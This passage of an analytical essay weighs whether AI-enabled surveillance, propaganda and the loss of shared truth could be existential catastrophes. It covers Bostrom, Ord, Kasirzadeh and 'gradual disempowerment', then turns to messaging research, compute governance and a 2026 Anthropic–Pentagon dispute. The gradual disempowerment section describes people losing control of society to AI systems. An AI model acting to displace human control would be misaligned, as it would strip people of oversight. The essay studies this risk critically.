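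Parts of the banking scenario have happened. In 2019 false rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw money, although the bank was solvent. The rumours were believable because the bank's share price had fallen. After a knife attack in Southport, England, in July 2024, official information came slowly, and invented stories about the attacker's identity fed riots against Muslims and migrants. Neither case needed a deepfake. The falsehoods did their damage within hours or days, before reliable information could spread, though people eventually learned the truth. Such cases make the scenarios plausible, but an exercise in which experts imagine crises can't show how likely one is.

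Seger describes the information environment as "suffering death by a thousand cuts". Her description is closer to the lay picture than her earlier paper was, but it is still of a gradual decline with many causes. The experts' remedies reflect this range of causes and include reviving local news, teaching people to judge sources, protecting computer systems, managing the risks of AI, and preparing platforms and governments for emergencies. Only one of their seven priorities, using digital signatures and watermarks to verify content, deals mainly with telling real material from fake.

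## Would losing freedom or shared truth be an existential catastrophe?

A loss of freedom would be an existential catastrophe if it were worldwide and irreversible. A dictatorship in one country would not normally count, and neither would a worldwide one that fell after a century. The loss of shared truth is less likely to qualify by itself, because people would have strong reasons to rebuild reliable sources. But it could make a permanent disaster more likely by weakening the response to a war, a pandemic or dangerous AI. Some researchers argue that many smaller harms from AI could add up to a permanent collapse, or that people could lose control of society without anyone seizing it. Their explanation of how the damage might build up is better than their explanation of why nobody could repair it.

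### Why permanence matters so much

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought existential risk into academic debate in 2002 with *Existential Risks*, which counted only extinction and losses that are both drastic and permanent. Under this definition, even a great evil doesn't qualify if humanity could eventually recover from it. Bostrom therefore classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as an "endurable" disaster, though he added that it could be final for persecuted ethnic groups.

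Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* graded disasters by scope and severity. To be existential, a disaster must affect all or almost all future generations, and it must kill people or drastically and permanently reduce their quality of life. Bostrom gives "ephemeral global tyranny" as an example of a disaster that falls short.

His estimate of the size of the future explains why he cares so much about duration. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for at least ten million billion lives. A worldwide tyranny that lasted a thousand years would blight about ten billion lives, or one-millionth of the total, while one that never ended would blight nearly all of them.

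This reasoning assumes that a life matters equally whenever someone lives it. A person who cares mainly about the next few generations will find the thousand-year tyranny almost as bad as the permanent one, and many people who fear a surveillance state probably think this way. They can agree with Bostrom about what would happen but disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

### Three kinds of dystopia

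In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe broadly enough to include tyranny. He describes three ways for humanity to lose its potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never reverse, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

Ord divides these dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives examples:

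- **Enforced dystopia.** Some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a local example.
- **Undesired dystopia.** Nobody wants it, but nobody can escape it alone. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help to kill anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the system, and it survives because nobody dares to stop first.
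- **Desired dystopia.** Most of its inhabitants approve of it, although it lacks what makes life worth living. Bostrom's example is a rich and complex civilisation of machines that feel nothing.

Each lay scenario resembles a different type of dystopia. The surveillance state is an enforced dystopia. Propaganda that nobody could resist would create a desired dystopia, since its victims would see no reason to change anything. Information collapse is closest to an undesired dystopia. Everyone would be better off with sources that all sides trusted, but each group has reason to keep its own sources as long as the others do.

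People's values affect what they would call a dystopia. The EA Forum entry points out that a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might use the word for a world in which everyone lived for ever as comfortably as the richest people do today, if far greater happiness had been possible. People would also disagree about whether the loss of freedom under permanent surveillance was a catastrophe or was justified by the safety and prosperity that came with it.

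### Is it global, is it permanent, and how much does it destroy?

A police state built on surveillance in one country leaves the rest of humanity free to develop, and perhaps to outlast it. The danger becomes global if one government rules the world or every country builds its own police state. Even then, the system would last thousands of years only if its yearly chance of collapse were tiny.

A regime that met both conditions could destroy humanity's potential in two ways. It might block new technology, which Bostrom treats as a form of permanent stagnation. Or it might develop advanced technology but use it so badly that people achieved only a small part of what they could have, which he calls a "flawed realisation". A permanent dictatorship could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it were rich and technologically advanced.

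For propaganda to cause an existential catastrophe, one system of persuasion would have to win over people in every country, defeat all competing messages and persuade each new generation. The shifts in opinion that researchers have measured so far are small by this standard, and most faded within months. If such a system succeeded, the damage would depend on what it taught. A population that wrongly adores its ruler but can still do science and correct its mistakes has lost much less than one that can't question anything.

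Confusion about what is true could spread to every country, but it is hard to see why it would last forever. Bostrom writes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse of civilisation must explain why recovery would not occur, and the same applies to a permanent loss of shared truth. Airlines, hospitals and banks can't operate on false information, so anyone who found a dependable way to check facts would have plenty of customers.

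Not everyone accepts this. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) note that some scholars consider threats to information existential in their own right, because they could lead to a world in which truth no longer means anything. Such a world might well be an existential catastrophe if it lasted. But defenders of this view would have to explain how people could lose the ability to check facts in every area of life, including those where mistakes quickly become obvious.

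### Lost truth as a risk factor

A society that can't agree on facts could still turn a survivable disaster into a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that makes it easier to see how. For existential catastrophes that begin with a disaster on the scale of civilisation:

*risk = chance of the disaster × (1 − chance of avoiding permanent loss once it happens)*

If the chance of such a disaster this century is 10%, and humanity would then have a 99% chance of avoiding permanent loss, the risk of permanent loss is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%. The loss of shared truth could worsen both numbers. False reports of an attack might start a war, and survivors who trusted nobody would find it harder to rebuild. If the chance of disaster rose to 12% and the chance of avoiding permanent loss fell to 98%, the risk would be 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.24%. These figures are invented, but they show how small changes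 in both numbers can more than double the risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that the danger of fake material should be judged by how far it obstructs coordination in an emergency, rather than by its quantity. For example, one false evacuation order may do more harm than a million fakes about celebrities.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of these connections. They wanted to know whether AI that already existed, or that engineers clearly knew how to build, could raise existential risk without becoming as capable as a human. On the left of the diagram is current AI, in the middle are the parts of society it affects, and on the right are the dangers. The main arrows connect them like this:

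| Effect of AI | What it changes | Where the arrows lead |
|---|---|---|
| An AI arms race | Relations between states | Unsafe advanced AI; less attention and money for other dangers |
| A greater chance of war between major powers | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological weapons |
| Surveillance | Relations between a state and its citizens | A stable repressive regime |
| Corporate lobbying and disputes over regulation | Relations between states and companies | Worse political decisions |
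| Filter bubbles, polarisation and false information | Social media | Worse political decisions, pandemics and climate change |

The links from social media have the most evidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, false claims about vaccines spread widely online. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that a polarised public elects politicians who refuse to compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws against any serious danger.

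Because surveillance has only one arrow, they tentatively consider it less of a concern than tension between states, which contributes to five of their six sources of risk. They admit that such comparisons are speculative. Counting arrows also ignores where each one leads. The arrows from social media lead to disasters that humanity would probably survive, while the one from surveillance leads straight to an existential catastrophe. That arrow also leaves out the hardest step, which is how a government with many cameras would become a regime that nothing can remove.

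### How smaller harms might add up

The diagram treats each path separately. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks what would happen if the harms made one another worse. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which one sudden event ends humanity or cripples it for good, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. The usual example of decisive risk is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paper clips and uses up the whole world doing so. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission does noticeable harm.

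She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040:

1. AI assistants and recommendation systems feed people personalised propaganda. Each success makes the next attempt easier, and deepfakes become so common that rational public debate is almost impossible.
2. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Fakes that imitate friends and colleagues make private messages unreliable too.
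3. Democracies adopt the mass surveillance that dictatorships already use. Citizens censor themselves and lose trust in their governments. Some resist, and governments respond by watching everyone more closely.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split into American and Chinese blocs.
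5. A cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out.
6. People who have learned to distrust officials and one another can't work together to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse beyond recovery.

In Kasirzadeh's story, manipulation, surveillance and distrust leave society too weak to cope with a blackout that it might otherwise have survived, though they don't destroy anything permanently themselves. The story ends with nobody able to restore order, whereas in the familiar lay version a strongman restores it after shared truth is lost.

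Whether damage accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. In a hypothetical society that breaks down at 100 points of damage, AI adds 2 points a year. If people repair a tenth of the existing damage each year, it levels off at 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 points, because at that level they repair 2 points a year. A sudden shock of 50 points would raise it to 70, after which it would fall back towards 20. If distrust cut the rate of repair to 1%, damage starting from zero would rise towards 200 points and pass 100 after about 69 years, even without a shock.

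Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore requires AI both to do harm and to weaken society's ability to repair itself. Distrust could plausibly weaken that ability, because most repairs require cooperation. But she describes many ways harms reinforce one another and few ways people respond to them successfully.

She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can disrupt economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because the world recovered from the pandemic's economic disruption, partly by sharing vaccines and knowledge through the same connections.

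### Does a slow decline deserve the name?

Another objection is that the accumulative view stretches the word "existential" to cover ordinary social problems. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that he uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. By that definition, decades of manipulation and surveillance would not count as an existential catastrophe, however badly they ended.

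But slow catastrophes have been part of the field from the beginning. In 2002 Bostrom called one of his four categories of existential risk "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation loses the things people value "gradually but irrevocably". Kasirzadeh disagrees with the conventional view about how a catastrophe would happen, but the collapse at the end of her scenario would be just as permanent as one that a rogue machine caused in a day.

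The objection is right about anyone who calls deepfakes or cameras existential in themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) helps to avoid that mistake by separating catastrophic risk from existential risk, which has a much higher bar. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill several million people or severely disrupt the world's social and political order. A worldwide information collapse could easily be catastrophic in this sense, even if people restored reliable sources fifty years later.

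### Losing control with no usurper

Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a society that keeps working while people lose their influence over it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. For more than a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives rulers a reason to educate and listen to them.

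AI could remove these reasons one at a time. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, a prospect that also worries Hadshar, could come to resemble oil-rich states that can ignore their citizens. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an idea could spread because it suited those systems, regardless of its effect on people.

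Trying to fix one of these systems can weaken another. If people lose their wages, the state can support them with taxes on AI companies, but they then depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

Gradual disempowerment differs from the accounts of power concentration mainly in that nobody has to plan it. Presidents and executives may also end up approving advice they can't assess, because those who refuse fall behind. Surveillance and propaganda still appear. Police AI stops unrest before it can put pressure on the government, and AI companions and news summaries shape what people believe without anyone intending to manipulate them.

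Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of this loss. In the milder one, people live comfortably while their influence shrinks towards nothing. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The extreme case would be an existential catastrophe on almost any view, if it lasted. The milder case is one only if losing control of the future is a terrible loss even for people who are content, as Kulveit and colleagues believe.

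They expect the result to be "global and permanent". It would be global because competition puts every country under the same pressure, and permanent because people whose work nobody needs could no longer exert pressure by striking or by withholding taxes or military service. This explains permanence better than Kasirzadeh does, because it identifies what people would have used to recover and why they would no longer have it. But the explanation depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly every role, including police and soldiers, before people decide to stop the process.

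### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that losing freedom or shared truth would be an existential catastrophe. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules to protect them from AI. In the example above, such resistance would raise the rate of repair.

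He also questions whether the outcome would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while in China the Communist Party controls how companies use AI. The technology is likely to spread at different speeds and with different results, so some societies could learn from the mistakes of others. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a cautious country risks falling behind. That risk is serious in war, but less serious when a country is deciding whether its judges or teachers should be human.

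Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it doesn't make the future look safe. He accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and strikers would have to act before AI could replace them. He also expects that groups whose livelihoods depend on AI could come into conflict with those it has displaced, and that fear of advanced AI might cause a social rupture before the technology arrives.

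Sienicki and Sienicki raise a similar difficulty for fears about dictators and powerful companies. In their October 2026 analysis they write, "Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment." As with other AI disasters, they want an explanation of why the safeguards would fail. They point out that spreading powerful AI widely is also dangerous, because the AI becomes harder to monitor.

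Their strict standard for permanence requires some reason why recovery would remain impossible, so a century without recovery is not enough. This is a sensible test of whether an outcome counts as existential, but a poor test of whether to take precautions, because nobody could be certain that an outcome met it until it was too late. As Bostrom observed in 2002, humanity can't learn to handle existential risks by trial and error.

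Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment also leaves open how influence is divided among people. Under an immortal dictator, one human would still direct civilisation, so it is unclear whether humanity would have lost control. Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopia avoids this problem because it depends on how bad the world is, not on who runs it.

The table compares the lay scenarios, including two of their variations, with the closest expert accounts:

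| Lay scenario | Nearest expert account | Missing step | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state or company watches everyone | Stable totalitarianism, an example of Ord's enforced dystopia | How the regime comes to cover the world and survives coups and weak heirs | No rival, successor or revolt can ever end it |
| Propaganda that nobody can resist | Ord's desired dystopia | How one message defeats all others, in every country | Every new generation accepts it, and nobody can question it |
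| Fabrications that leave no shared facts | A risk factor, as in the diagram by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | How confusion turns a war or pandemic into a loss that survivors can't repair | The disaster destroys the means of rebuilding |
| Fakes lead to disorder, then to a strongman with cameras | Accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it | Why people fail to repair the damage at each stage | Society loses the ability to repair itself, or the strongman's regime can never fall |
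| Everyone comes to depend on a few technology firms | Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it | Why people don't change course while they still have leverage | The economy and the state no longer need people, who have nothing left to withhold |

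## What do these fears mean for warnings and policy?

Campaigners who want people to act on AI will probably do better to talk about familiar harms than extinction, though the main study of this question did not test surveillance or deepfakes. The harms they emphasize also affect which protections people ask for. Someone who fears surveillance may support limits on government power that would make a permanent dictatorship less likely, while someone who fears deepfakes may be satisfied with labels on videos. Some protections are themselves dangerous, because a government that could watch everyone, shut down computers or delete falsehoods to prevent a disaster could use the same powers to stay in office.

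### Which warnings make people act

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact their local representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored about zero if participants picked it as most and least compelling equally often.

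This method prevents people from calling everything alarming, as they can in surveys that ask for ratings. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although adults under 25 ranked them fourth of the six.

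Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly AI could improve, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. If they are right, warnings about surveillance and deepfakes should be effective, since most people carry a phone that records their location and many have seen a faked video. But familiarity can't be enough, because inequality is also familiar and messages about it did poorly.

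The results show which messages people prefer, but people may not act on those messages. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also predates the AI break-ins of summer 2026, which may have made warnings about losing control of AI seem less abstract.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

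Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm by drawing attention away from existing problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Everyone then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

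The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

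This fits Clearer Thinking's survey, where people who worried about one danger from AI tended to worry about the others. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that this is usual. But the critics' complaint is partly about limited resources, such as research money, newspaper space and legislators' time. A parliament that spends a month on rogue AI has a month less for police cameras, even if its members care about both.

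Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated the impact of existential and present harms about equally. That is surprising, because the voters Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed thought extinction much more damaging than economic or ethical harms. If many people don't see a great difference in scale between existential and present harms, they won't learn to see one from a campaign about deepfakes.

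### When a familiar fear leads to the wrong remedy

The main argument against leading with familiar harms is that the campaign may succeed and still miss the larger danger. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that public pressure could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which would calm people without making governments any better at controlling AI. The table gives examples of what a remedy might leave untouched:

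| Fear | Remedy people might demand | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Labels on AI-made videos | One company or government has far better AI than anyone else |
| Propaganda | A ban on undisclosed bots | The owner of a popular assistant slants what it tells people |
| Surveillance | A warrant before police use AI to watch someone | AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse an illegal order |

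Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the right laws can deal with both kinds of danger. If news of chatbots harming children led a government to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, the same rules would apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy. They call the comparison a guide rather than a prediction, and say that campaigners would have to make the connection deliberately.

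Surveillance is a better starting point than deepfakes for explaining the experts' concern about power concentration. A voter who asks why the police should have so much power over everyone is only one step from asking who will control an army of obedient machines, while a voter who wants labels on videos is much further from that question.

Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk about deepfakes because the topic polls well are steering people by concealing their reasons, and the public may trust them less when it finds out. They can avoid this by talking about familiar harms that they consider serious and saying openly what else worries them.

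### What people want from government

In Anthropic's Public Record, 71% of Americans said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Of the eight areas the survey asked about, only privacy (56%) and child safety (52%) had majority support for more than a minimal government role. Liability for harm fell just short, at 49%.

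Few people trust those who would regulate AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 20% trusted the federal government. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%. When people chose up to three measures that would help ensure AI benefits humanity, 47% chose legal liability for AI companies and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.

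Many people therefore want a government they distrust to protect their privacy. These views can be consistent, because a law can restrain the government as well as companies, and a court can enforce it without trusting either. But we can't tell from the survey question whose snooping people had in mind, and someone who wants the government to stop advertisers from tracking them may not have thought about limits on the police.

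### Watching everyone to prevent a disaster

Protection against one catastrophe could make another more likely. The best-known example is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation unless the world is much better governed than it is now. An easy recipe for making a nuclear bomb from household materials would be one.

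Bostrom identifies two gaps that leave the world exposed. Governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and countries have no dependable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. To close the first gap, governments would need policing that almost never fails. If one person in a million would use the household bomb, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 potential bombers, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

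Only surveillance of nearly everyone could come close to that standard. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell describes one system that Bostrom has discussed. Each person would wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras pointing in several directions, and AI would monitor the recordings. Bostrom told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require such surveillance. In an exchange about *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critic of the proposal conceded that Bostrom offers one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against others, and doesn't reach an overall verdict. Bostrom also discusses the danger of totalitarianism.

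Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or halves global output for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events, but not from a permanent dictatorship.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a black ball this century, global surveillance would prevent 90% of such disasters, and one in five of them would otherwise be permanent. Surveillance would then lower existential risk by 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 1.8 percentage points. If it adds more than 1.8 points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, it makes an existential catastrophe more likely overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But surveillance that could find eight bombers among eight billion people could also find nearly every dissident, so the added risk of dictatorship is probably not negligible.

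A possible compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance and switch it on only if a black ball appears, an idea Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". This would spare people from constant monitoring in the meantime. However, someone would have to control the system, and a ruler who wanted to use it could declare an emergency.

### Control of computing power

Governments could instead control the computers needed to build dangerous AI, which would be much less intrusive than cameras around people's necks. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why computing power is easier to control than data or software. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. An owner can keep others from using a chip, whereas software is easy to copy. Officials can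 measure how much computing power someone has, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

Governments could use these facts to find out who is building powerful AI, influence what they build and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of chips, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and hardware that lets an authority enforce rules remotely. They warn that careless versions of these measures could threaten privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power.

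Remote enforcement risks concentrating power, because an official who can shut down a terrorist's computers can also shut down those of an opposition party, a newspaper or a rival company. A government that decides who may train advanced AI could give itself and its favourites a monopoly, like the secret council in Hadshar's scenario.

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for controls on computing. Governments should exempt small-scale computing, use technology that protects privacy, and reserve controls for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. They should also review the list of controlled technologies periodically and build legal and procedural safeguards into every control.

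Sastry and colleagues consider one mechanism that would divide power by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. If three parties decide independently and each has a 10% chance of approving an abuse, the chance that all three approve it is 1 in 1,000. This protection largely disappears if one party appoints the other two.

The exemption for small-scale computing may be hard to keep. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms and hardware can undermine controls on computing power, and that some dangerous specialised models need little of it. As the amount needed for a dangerous system falls, governments will have to monitor a larger number of smaller computers or accept that some dangerous systems will go unmonitored. Controls that begin with a few dozen data centres could eventually extend to universities and small businesses.

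### When policing falsehood becomes censorship

Efforts to protect shared truth raise the same problem, because someone has to decide what is false. In March 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and used the law against people who described the war in Ukraine accurately. A government could use AI to enforce such a law across millions of private messages.

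Well-meaning censors also make mistakes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, as the US government and many scientists took the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. Facebook had been suppressing one side of a question that was open throughout. Mistakes like this can damage trust in the institutions that shared truth depends on.

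Defenders of regulation can reply that doing nothing also silences people, since a swarm of fake accounts can drive a journalist out of public life. They can also point to protections that don't require a judge of truth:

- Digital signatures leave viewers to decide what a recording means.
- A fact-check adds information without deleting anything, and as Schiff and colleagues found, it can cancel out the liar's dividend.
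- A platform can remove a thousand accounts because one operator secretly runs them all, whatever they say.
- A narrow law can ban a specific deception that courts know how to recognise, such as telling voters the wrong date for an election.

Even these measures can help a surveillance state. The simplest way to keep out fake accounts is to make every user show identification, which would also end anonymous dissent. Engineers have proposed digital credentials that prove a user is a real person without revealing which one. Their value depends on whether the issuer can be prevented from recording who holds each credential.

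### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a legal dispute arose in the United States over who may use AI to watch a population. The Defense Department was using Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis and military planning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's contract terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

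Amodei gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). US law allows the government to buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a whole population. "Any lawful use" could therefore include a kind of mass surveillance that legislators never considered. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

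Fortune (2026) reports that Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth declared that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said had previously been reserved for US adversaries, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions:

- **California, 27 August.** A federal judge found that the government had punished the company for its views, which Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports she called "unlawful retaliation". As Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains, the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.
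- **Washington, 25 September.** In a separate case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

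The Pentagon demanded freedom to do anything legal, but the dispute isn't evidence that it was planning mass surveillance. A government can reasonably object to an unelected supplier setting limits on national defence, and people who fear rule by technology companies might agree. But the case shows that a company can refuse to provide a tool of surveillance, much as an official can refuse an order, and that refusing can harm the company. The refusal also had limited effect, since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. A law requiring a warrant would bind every supplier and every future government, but Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* described Congress as largely absent from the dispute.

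### What Americans thought of the dispute

Polls found more support for Anthropic than for the Pentagon, but much of it depended on party. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a 25 February survey of 1,976 adults that a technology think tank commissioned. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,541 registered voters.

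| View | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant is unconstitutional | ITIF | 70% | 74% | 71% |
| AI-powered mass surveillance is too dangerous | ITIF | 54% | 63% | 45% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used | ITIF | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Sides with Anthropic | Change Research | 47% | 78% | 14% |
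| Sides with Hegseth | Change Research | 31% | 4% | 62% |

Democrats and Republicans nearly agreed about warrants but were far apart on a question that mentioned Hegseth. A campaign for a general rule might therefore win bipartisan support that a campaign for Anthropic would not. Change Research's wording also matters. It contrasted Anthropic's rules "to prevent misuse" with a duty to support national defence "without conditions", so the answers may reflect opinions about companies' freedom more than opinions about surveillance.

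Other polls had similar problems. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 76% of adults were concerned that AI could enable "unprecedented government surveillance", but an advocacy group sponsored the poll and the word "unprecedented" encourages concern. The research firm EMI-RS (2026) found that support in the dispute was evenly divided overall.

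In ITIF's survey, taken the day before Anthropic's refusal, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When asked whom they trusted on decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, more than chose any other group. The military and AI companies were each chosen by 14%, and 25% weren't sure whom to trust.
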